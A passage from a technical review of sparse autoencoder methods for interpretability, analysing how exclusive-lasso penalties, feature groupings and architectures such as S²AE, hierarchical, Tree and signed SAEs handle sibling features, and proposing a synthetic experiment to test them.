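The similarity rule also selects the wrong pairs for siblings. Kong and colleagues wanted to eliminate redundant features, so they grouped those with similar values. Exclusive latents are never active together, so their similarity by this measure is zero. If we compared the atoms' directions instead, siblings that have absorbed their parent could have a cosine of 0.5, as in the earlier example. But siblings with perpendicular atoms would have a cosine of zero and would not be grouped at any positive threshold.

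In four classification tasks, with a threshold of 0.90 and half of the features kept, the exclusive lasso alone was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the lasso. Adding an l1 term raised the advantage to between 1.5 and 2.6 points. A reviewer suggested that the results might depend on how closely related the grouped features were, and Kong and colleagues agreed that this was an implicit assumption. Without a comparison against arbitrary groups, we can't credit the gain to the choice of pairs.

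### Random groups

When no grouping is available, Huang and Liu divide the features at random into m groups of equal size. They prove that if the number of truly relevant features is at least of order m log m, then with high probability every group gets a similar number of them.

This guarantees an even spread, not exclusion. Their suggested number of groups is proportional to s/log s, which for 64 relevant features and a constant of 1 means about 15 groups with roughly four relevant features each. If one used 64 groups instead, in the hope of one relevant feature per group, about 37% of the groups would contain none, and others would contain several. (Both figures are derivations.)

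The random groups still worked well for prediction. On artificial data with 5,040 features and one relevant feature per true group, a classifier with random groups did slightly worse than one with the true groups but better than a standard classifier and a sparse one. It also had the highest accuracy on eight of ten real data sets, though sometimes by only about 0.2 percentage points. So an improvement over the plain lasso does not show that the grouping is correct.

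Even random groups can look exclusive in a sparse dictionary. If 34 of 16,384 equally common, independent atoms are active on each token and the groups have four atoms each, about 90% of tokens have no group with more than one active atom, which corresponds to the saving of 0.15 bits calculated earlier.

### Groups from a taxonomy

Groups can also come from a database such as WordNet, which records which labels are kinds of others but not which labels exclude each other. *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, by Deng, Ding and colleagues, distinguishes image labels that exclude each other, like "dog" and "cat", from those that overlap, like "husky" and "puppy". WordNet's entries under "person" include "child", "male" and "female", so treating all entries under the same parent as exclusive would imply that a child can't be male or female.

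Deng and colleagues therefore assumed that labels were "exclusive whenever possible", meaning that two labels are exclusive unless they share a descendant. This rule correctly lets "canine" and "domestic animal" overlap when "dog" is listed under both. But because it infers exclusion from a missing entry, it makes "husky" and "puppy" exclusive unless the taxonomy has an entry for husky puppies.

They tested the resulting graph on photographs with 1,000 specific labels and 820 broader ones. After they replaced 90% of the specific training labels with broader ones, their classifier ranked the correct specific label first for 55.3% of test images, compared with 52.9% for the best alternative. But the 1,000 specific labels had been selected to be mutually exclusive, so the test couldn't reveal false exclusions among them. It also didn't separate the benefit of the exclusions from that of the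 hierarchy.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-label visual classification with label exclusive context*, had already applied an exclusive lasso with overlapping groups to image labels, taking the exclusive groups as given. Both studies used named categories, but an SAE's latents are unnamed, so one must first match each latent to a concept. A latent that covers half a species or two species has no proper place in the taxonomy.

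Sibling groups also miss conflicts between features at different levels of the hierarchy. "Husky" belongs to a group of breeds and "cat" to a group of species, so no group contains both. This is harmless if the "dog" latent is active on huskies and competes with "cat". But if "husky" has absorbed "dog", nothing discourages a code with both "husky" and "cat". A matrix like that of Gregor and colleagues covers this pair, because neither atom is an ancestor of the other.

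### Groups from co-occurrence

The remaining option is to look at which latents are active together. Grouping latents that are never active together is unreliable, because most latents are rare, and rare latents seldom coincide anyway.

If two independent latents are each active on one token in 10,000, the probability that both are active on a given token is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million tokens. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the expected number of co-occurrences is 0.1, so about 90% of such pairs are never active together. Even in 100 million tokens, 37% never are. Reducing this share to 5% requires an expected count of three, and therefore 300 million tokens.

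A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. If all the latents were independent and this rare, 300 million tokens would still leave some 6.7 million pairs that never met. Bringing the expected number of such false discoveries below one would take about 1.9 billion tokens. (The calculation treats tokens as independent, whereas real text repeats its topics.)

Knowing the parent greatly reduces the number of tokens needed. For example, two latents might be active only on tokens about animals, which make up 1% of the text, with each active on 1% of those tokens. If they are independent among animal tokens, we expect both to be active on one in 10,000 of them, or one in a million tokens overall. An expected count of three then requires three million tokens, a hundredth as many as before.

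In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found groups of latents by first looking for a parent latent. They trained Top-k SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and machine learning abstracts. For each pair of easily interpretable latents, they counted how often the two activated together, divided by the frequency of one of them, and dropped weak links. They then kept the strongest links that form a tree and directed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. A common latent and the rarer ones below it form a "feature family". They removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find finer families.

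O'Neill and colleagues report that the children in a family rarely occur together. Their evidence is the ratio of parent–child to child–child co-occurrence, whose median ranged from 11.75 in one astronomy SAE to 1.22 in one machine-learning SAE. If both kinds of co-occurrence are averaged over pairs, a ratio of 1.22 means that siblings occur together almost as often as parent and child do. A high ratio doesn't prove exclusion either. If each child is active only when its parent is, on a share q of the parent's abstracts, and independently of its siblings, the ratio is 1/q, so q = 8.5% would produce 11.75. Abstracts are also long enough to cover two sibling topics, so the results might differ for single tokens.

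Coverage is also limited, since between 23% and 41% of the features belonged to a family that met the standard for interpretability. The rest would need groups from another source, or would each form a group of one, for which the exclusive lasso is only a ridge penalty.

Absorption causes errors in both approaches. If the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs and cats, it never fires together with "dog" or "cat", so a search for parents misses it. A search for latents that never fire together finds "animal", "dog" and "cat" and groups them as siblings. Applying the exclusive lasso to that group would reinforce the absorption that caused the mistake.

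### How a wrong grouping confirms itself

The same feedback can occur with unrelated concepts. Suppose someone puts "dog" and "brown" in one group. For a brown dog with magnitudes (3, 1), the exclusive lasso at L = 1 returns (1.5, 0). "Brown" disappears from the code, and a later count shows that the two latents are never active together. If training continues, the SAE can recover the lost information by learning a new atom for brown dogs, after which "dog" and "brown" no longer need to be active together. Both the codes and the dictionary then contain an exclusion that was not in the data.

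A method that learns its groups can also fail to correct a wrong one. If strong inhibition keeps two atoms from being active together, an update that lowers inhibition only between atoms that are active together will leave it high. The soft penalty of Gregor and colleagues reduces this risk because it still allows both atoms to be active when that improves the reconstruction enough.

Limiting the number of allowed combinations of atoms can also force exclusion. Szlam, Gregor and LeCun (2012), in *Fast approximations to structured sparse coding and applications to object classification*, learned groups along with a dictionary, but their groups were sets of atoms that may be active together. They assigned each data point to the group that reconstructed it best, then chose new atoms for each group based on its data points, and updated the dictionary to fit. They trained 256 atoms and 512 groups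 of five on 500,000 image patches. Fifteen atoms ended up in more than 30 groups each, while 47 were in only one.

A group of five atoms contains ten pairs, so 512 groups cover at most 5,120 of the 32,640 possible pairs. The remaining pairs, at least 84% of the total, can never be active together, whatever the images contain.

### Testing a grouping

The codes used to test a grouping should come from an SAE trained without that grouping, or from tokens that people have labelled. Otherwise the test may only measure the effect of the penalty. The following checks are proposals derived from the calculations above, except where a source is named.

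Selecting the groups on one half of the text and counting co-occurrences on the held-out half can expose exclusions that arose by chance. Suppose independence predicts three co-occurrences in each half. About 5% of independent pairs will have none in the first half, but those pairs will average three in the second, while truly exclusive pairs will stay at zero. If independence predicts only 0.1 co-occurrences in each half, independent pairs will usually have none in the second half either, and the test can't distinguish them from exclusive pairs.

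To test whether the particular grouping matters, one can retrain the SAE with shuffled groups, which have the same sizes but different members, and compare the reconstruction error and the recovery of known concepts. This comparison is necessary because Huang and Liu succeeded even with random groups. The shuffle should exchange only latents of similar frequency, since groups of rare latents look more exclusive than groups of common ones. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues used randomised siblings as a control for their WordNet families but did not match token frequency.

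The residual can also reveal a suppressed feature. In the brown-dog example, the code leaves out one unit of "brown", so the "brown" atom has a correlation of 1 with the residual. If the atoms are perpendicular, the correlation is zero for a black dog. The penalty has probably suppressed a latent if its correlations cluster around zero on some dog tokens and well above zero on others. If the atoms overlap, a large correlation could also come from a similar feature, so one should refit those tokens without the group penalty and check whether the reconstruction improves on held-out data.

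One can also test the penalty by adding a deliberately wrong group, such as "dog" and "brown", whose members are known to occur together. If their trained latents exclude each other as cleanly as those for "dog" and "cat", the penalty is strong enough to create exclusivity by itself, so clean separation within the other groups is no evidence that those groups are right.

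## Competition between latents in sparse autoencoders

Several sparse autoencoders make parts of the code compete, but these parts are rarely siblings under one parent. They may be regions of an image, whole groups of latents, or the two ends of one direction. A design that makes siblings compete must also allow a whole group to be inactive, since most groups have no active member on a given token. Only a test on data with known features can show whether the competition recovers those features.

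### Regions that compete for a latent

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* presents S²AE, which adds an exclusive penalty to a Top-k SAE. S²AE works on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text as input. The model splits an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each patch, much as it does for a text token. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for a park bench may also fire on the grass around it. S²AE is designed to confine each latent to one region.

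It first divides every image into 20 regions. Patches end up in the same region if they attend strongly to each other, averaged over the model's layers, and lie close together. For region g and latent j, let s_gj be the Euclidean length of the latent's activity over the region's patches. With N latents, the exclusive term is

(1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g s_gj)²

For a latent that is active in two regions, the square expands to s₁ⱼ² + s₂ⱼ² + 2s₁ⱼs₂ⱼ. The product joins two regions of one latent, and no product anywhere in the formula joins two latents. Regions therefore compete for a latent, but "dog" and "cat" don't compete for a region. A sibling penalty would add up the siblings inside the square and the regions outside it. The table compares the two for an image with two regions, where every active latent has s = 1. (It leaves out the factor 1/N, and the values are derivations.)

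| Active latents | S²AE's term | Sibling penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" in region 1, "cat" in region 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Dog" and "cat" both in region 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Dog" in both regions | 4 | 2 |

The last row implies that if an image contains two dogs in different regions, S²AE's term is lower when the SAE uses separate latents for them than when one "dog" latent covers both. The paper's pictures include a possible case, in which the ordinary SAE had a latent for "person" but S²AE distinguished the individuals in the scene. The paper describes this as finer detail, but separating the people would lower the penalty even if they differed only in where they stood.

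S²AE learned latents for two sibling breeds, pugs and Pomeranians, without any competition between them, but each latent also had an unrelated second meaning. The pug latent responded to the word "umpire" in text, and the Pomeranian latent responded to the breed in text but to city skylines in images.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula goes back to *Combined Group and Exclusive Sparsity for Deep Neural Networks* (Yoon and Hwang, 2017), which applied it to a network's weights. The penalty makes weights compete for features, so that different weights fit separate sets of features. Yoon and Hwang also add a group-sparsity term that allows some sharing, and report networks that are more compact and perform better than the full ones.

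In S²AE's version of the formula, each column of a matrix is a group, and the entries within a column compete. The matrix contains activity instead of weights, with one row per region and one column per latent, so the regions compete for each latent. Transposing the matrix would make all 114,688 latents, including "dog" and "brown", compete for each region. The sibling penalty would also require restricting each sum to the children of one parent.

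### What the binary gates do

S²AE also replaces every positive activation with 1 before computing the penalty, but passes the gradient back as if the activations were unchanged. The length s_gj is then the square root of the number of patches in region g on which latent j is active.

Suppose a latent is active on 16 patches of one region and one stray patch of another. The lengths are 4 and 1, which sum to 5. The slope of the squared sum is 2 × 5/4 = 2.5 for each of the 16 patches and 2 × 5/1 = 10 for the stray one, so the penalty pushes the stray activation towards zero four times as hard, however weak or strong it is. For a latent that is active in only one region, the slope is 2 per patch, again regardless of strength. The ordinary exclusive lasso also pushes on such a latent, but its push fades to zero as the activation shrinks, whereas the constant slope can turn a latent off completely.

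A second term, the group lasso, adds up the lengths s_gj without squaring them. This term is 4 if 16 patches of a region share one latent, and 16 if each patch has its own. The exclusive term is the same in both cases, so it is the group lasso that encourages the patches of a region to share latents.

### Results and ablations

The main score measures how well each active latent matches a region. It is the largest overlap, measured as intersection over union, between the set of patches on which the latent fires and any region. At layer 15, the mean overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The SAE explained more than 99% of the variance with 180 to 215 active latents, depending on the layer, instead of the fixed 256.

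These regions come from the same clustering method that the penalty uses during training. If the clustering splits a dog into two regions, a latent for half the dog scores better than a latent for the whole dog. The rise in overlap shows that the penalty works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the latents represent better concepts.

The ablation separates the two terms. "Agreement within regions" is the overlap between the sets of latents active on two patches of the same region.

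| Exclusive term | Group term | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Yes | No | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| No | Yes | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive term accounts for the whole gain in overlap, but on its own it more than halves the agreement within regions. This is possibly because latents active all over an image make any two patches look alike, and the exclusive term penalises these latents most. The group term restores part of the lost agreement. The printed formulas divide the exclusive term by 114,688 latents and the group term by 20 regions. With the published strengths, the group term should therefore push about 70 times as hard as the exclusive term on a latent that covers 16 patches of one region. Since the exclusive term has the larger effect in the ablation, the code may scale the terms differently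 from the formulas.

The monosemanticity score provides a check that doesn't depend on the regions. It uses a separate model, SigLIP 2, to measure how similar the inputs that activate a latent are. Among latents with both a visual and a textual meaning, the visual score at layer 15 rose from 0.492 to 0.518 with the penalties. But the share of such latents fell from 68% to 40%, while the share of purely visual ones rose from 27% to 58% and their score fell from 0.479 to 0.441. Weighting the two kinds by their shares gives an overall visual score of 0.488 without the penalties and 0.473 with them. The same calculation gives a gain at layer 5, from 0.507 to 0.538, and small losses at layers 10 and 20. The reported improvement therefore comes partly from a change in which latents have both meanings.

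### One winner in every group

An autoencoder can also enforce exclusivity within groups by construction. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) compares several methods that do this, including an autoencoder whose code consists of N groups of K cells. The encoder gives each cell a score, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and sets the highest cell in each group to 1 and the rest to 0. The noise makes each cell win with the probability given by a softmax of the group's scores. The hard choice has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a softmax instead. This design closely resembles Hinton and Zemel's pools of units from 1994.

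Siblings compete here, but every group must have an active latent on every token. A "species" group, for example, must activate an animal latent even on the token "Tuesday". The active latent also always has weight 1, so the shift ambiguity between always-active groups remains.

Training also adds a term that pushes all the cells in a group to win equally often. This prevents cells from going unused, but real siblings are seldom equally common. Suppose 70% of animals are dogs, 20% cats and 10% horses. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal use, so a group with one cell per species has a penalty of 0.30. If the group instead splits the dogs evenly between two cells and merges cats with horses, the penalty falls to about 0.003. Adding a cell that contributes nothing to the reconstruction would let a group stay silent, but the equal-use term would have to exempt that cell,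 because it should win on almost every token.

Ramos and colleagues score the codes by how well they preserve similarities between inputs, and find that methods that use the cells more evenly tend to preserve these similarities less well. This score doesn't measure whether a method recovers known features. Exclusivity alone is weak evidence that a method has learned anything, because their untrained baseline is also perfectly exclusive within each group. It multiplies each input by a fixed random matrix and keeps one winner per group.

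### One child for each active parent

The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues allows a whole group of latents to stay inactive by attaching every group to a parent latent. A top-level SAE picks 32 parents for each activation vector. Each parent has its own small SAE, called an expert, which projects the vector into a few dimensions, picks one child and adds the child's contribution to the parent's. An expert runs only if its parent is active.

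In the paper's text and main equation, at most one child fires per active parent, although the pseudocode omits the step that selects a single child. In practice, exactly one child nearly always fires, because the activation function rarely returns an exact zero. A token such as "creature" would therefore be assigned a species even though it doesn't name one, but the weight might be very small. In a test on Gemma's output vocabulary, the selected child was only weakly active for most words.

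In one version, each expert has 16 children in a four-dimensional space, so the children can't all be linearly independent. Exclusive children can still be told apart as long as no two lie on the same line, as with the weekdays in a plane.

A hard rule allows only one active child per expert, even when the children's concepts can occur together. An expert for question words had children for "what", "where" and "who", and a single token can only be one of these. But an expert for airports had children for US airports, for the token "airport" and for the size of an airport. A sentence about a large American airport concerns at least two of these, but the code can express only one. Since the rule prevents these children from being active together, counting their co-occurrences would not show how often the concepts occur together.

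Muchane and colleagues report that their SAE shows less absorption than a standard SAE on the first-letter test. Its most active latents also overlapped more between English sentences and their French translations. When they compared the top eight latents on the last token of each sentence with the top eight for its translation, an average of 8.4 out of 16 were not shared, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. These experiments use Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. The architecture also doesn't require a child to be perpendicular to its parent. The main safeguard against a parent that serves only as a switch is an extra loss, with weight 0.1, on the reconstruction from the parents alone. This loss plays the same role as the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE.

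### Groups that compete as wholes

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) make groups of latents compete with each other, instead of the latents within each group. Their SAE for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six latents. For each token, it computes the Euclidean length of each group's activity, keeps every latent in the 20 groups with the greatest length, and sets the rest to zero. This is a hard version of the group lasso described earlier.

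The aim is to represent a feature with several dimensions, such as the circle of months, with a single group instead of many separate latents. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that 77 latents of an ordinary SAE responded to month names, compared with only eight of their groups. One of these groups contained the whole circle in calendar order.

They also prove why an l1 penalty tends to split such a feature. Suppose two perpendicular unit atoms v₁ and v₂ span a plane, and the data lie on a circle in that plane. The lasso at strength λ shrinks both weights by λ, so a point with two large positive weights leaves the residual λ(v₁ + v₂). A new unit atom halfway between v₁ and v₂ has an inner product of 1.41λ with this residual. Because this exceeds λ, adding the atom lowers the loss, even though v₁ and v₂ can already reproduce every point.

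By the same derivation, exclusive siblings remove this incentive. If every point lies on v₁ or on v₂, the residual is λv₁ or λv₂, and its inner product with the halfway atom is only 0.71λ, too small for the atom to become active. The incentive returns if a model spreads probability over both siblings. Whether an l1 SAE splits the plane of a sibling group therefore depends on whether the data mix the siblings.

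On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals. Mean absorption was 23.9% for their design, compared with 46.4% for the best standard design, a Matryoshka SAE. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, and short descriptions predicted a group's activity less well than a single latent's. They also tested whether the latents that detect a family reveal which member is present. A classifier using one group of six latents named the correct member in 86.2% of cases, compared with 68.9% for one using up to six latents from the best standard SAE.

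This last comparison favours the groups because Dalili and Mahdavi chose the standard latents by how well each detected the whole family. A latent that fires only on "Monday" would miss most weekdays and score poorly, though it is just what the classifier needs to recognise Mondays.

A group of this kind can at best identify the space that siblings share, not the individual siblings. It follows from the objective that rotating a group's six coordinates, and its atoms to match, doesn't change the reconstruction, the group's length or the rank penalty, so no particular atom has to represent "Monday". The group may also span too large a space. In artificial data with known subspaces, the groups matched to one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 4.2 with the rank penalty and 7.1 without it.

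### Children that follow their parents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lets a child latent fire only if its parent does, but puts no limit on how many siblings fire together. It assigns every latent in a lower layer of the tree to a parent and moves unused children to other parents during training. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on.

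Cao and colleagues report that siblings occur together less than 3% of the time, which might suggest that exclusivity emerges without competition. The sparsity limits alone could explain much of it. In the sparsest two-layer version, about 26 latents are active in the parent layer and six in the child layer, so an active parent has on average at most 0.23 active children. If a parent has ten children that fire independently and equally often, each is active on about 2.3% of the parent's tokens. When one child is active, any particular sibling is then active 2.3% of the time as well. The reported rate is therefore compatible with independent siblings. (This calculation is a derivation from the published settings.)

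They also found that firing together isn't enough to identify a parent. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore added a second condition, that the child's and parent's atoms both point roughly along the direction of a linear classifier trained to detect when the child fires. On GPT-2, Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Top-k and Matryoshka SAEs did.

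The condition on directions can't tell whether a child contains part of its parent. Cao and colleagues score a pair by the smaller of the two cosines with the classifier's direction. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors for a parent and child of equal strength, and let the classifier point along p + c. The true child c, a half-tilted child c + ½p and a fully absorbed child p + c all give a score of 0.71, because the parent's cosine sets the score. A child that has lost too much of the parent, c − p, gives zero. (These values are derivations.)

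### Two opposites on one latent

The most direct way to prevent two features from being active together is to store them as the positive and negative values of one number. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) does this for pairs such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Each latent projects the activation vector onto its atom, rescales the result and compares it with two thresholds. The latent is positive if the rescaled value is above the upper threshold, negative if it is below the lower one, and zero in between, so at most one feature in the pair can be active.

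This works without loss only if the two features point in opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues show that for two exclusive, equally common features whose directions have a cosine of c ≤ 0, a single atom loses at least a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This minimum is one half for perpendicular features and one quarter for two of three siblings spaced evenly around their mean, where c = −0.5. In the earlier example, the parent atom takes up the mean of "dog" and "cat" and leaves them as exact opposites, so one signed latent would be enough for both.

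With 16,384 latents, the signed SAE reconstructed activations of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B about as well as an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768. At 64 active latents per token, its share of variance explained (R²) ranged from 0.008 lower to 0.022 higher than the gated SAE's, and its fraction of latents that never fired was 0.35 to 0.82 lower. Depending on the model, site and width, 4% to 77% of its latents fired often enough on both sides to measure.

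Two features that share a latent are seldom opposites in meaning. In an audit where the judge didn't know which method had produced each latent, the judge rarely found nameable opposites, whether the latents came from the signed SAE or any of the alternatives. For example, one latent had Parent Revolution, a school-reform group, on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. The benefit of sharing seems to come mostly from combining unrelated features that are rarely active together.

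Wieciech and colleagues also tested the signed SAE on data with known features. They generated signals along random axes, each of which could be positive, negative or inactive, and the signed SAE matched a gated SAE twice as wide. An axis can't be positive and negative at once, so this tests recovery of mutually exclusive pairs, but it covers only exact opposites and has no parent features.

### An experiment with sibling latents

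The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What competes | Can a group be silent? | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²AE | Image regions, for a latent | Yes | Real activations |
| One-hot groups | Cells in a group | No | Images |
| Subspace-aware SAE | Whole groups | Yes | Real activations and known subspaces |
| Hierarchical SAE | Children of one parent | Yes, if the parent is inactive | Real activations |
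| Tree SAE | All latents in a layer | Yes | Real activations |
| Signed SAE | Two ends of an axis | Yes | Real activations and known axes |

None of them puts an exclusive penalty on sibling latents and then checks the result against known parents and children. The experiment proposed below would do both, and its predictions come from the derivations in earlier sections.

The data could consist of 200 families in 256 dimensions, each with one parent and four perpendicular children. If each parent is active on 2% of samples and has one active child in 80% of those cases, an average sample contains about seven active atoms. A second data set should keep the same frequencies but let siblings fire independently once their parent is active. Training every SAE on both sets separates the effect of mutually exclusive siblings in the data from that of an objective that encourages exclusivity.

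Four objectives need comparing: a plain l1 penalty, l1 plus the group lasso, l1 plus the exclusive lasso, and a rule that keeps the largest sibling in each group if it exceeds a threshold. The exclusive lasso needs the l1 term because alone it would keep almost every group active. Parents should stay outside their children's groups, and all the SAEs should have the same width and non-negative weights. Since the penalties shrink weights by different amounts, one should choose their strengths to give equal reconstruction error on held-out samples, and repeat the comparison after refitting the active weights by least squares.

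Shuffling the groups is a useful control only after the latents have learned features, because latents are interchangeable before training. One should therefore train a plain l1 SAE first, match its latents to the known features, and then continue training with each penalty, once with the true families and once with shuffled ones. This matching is possible only in artificial data, so success would not show that anyone can find the groups in a language model.

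The direction score should include the parent's component in each learned child atom, which Peng and colleagues removed in their simulations. The tilt t comes from writing the learned atom as a multiple of c + tp plus a remainder. If parent and child strengths all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the earlier calculation predicts a tilt of about 39° for the lasso and 27° for the exclusive lasso. If strengths range from 0 to 1, both tilts should be close to zero. The one-winner rule doesn't penalise the size of the weights, so its tilts should vary from one random seed to the next.

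For firing, one should record the precision and recall of each child latent, how often the wrong sibling wins, and whether the parent latent is active on samples that contain a child, as well as the number of copies of a child in other families' groups, because the exclusive lasso rewards them. If the true families reduce confusion between siblings and the shuffled ones don't, the family structure itself has helped to choose the active sibling. If the tilts still stay near 27°, the exclusive lasso has improved that choice without recovering the children's directions.
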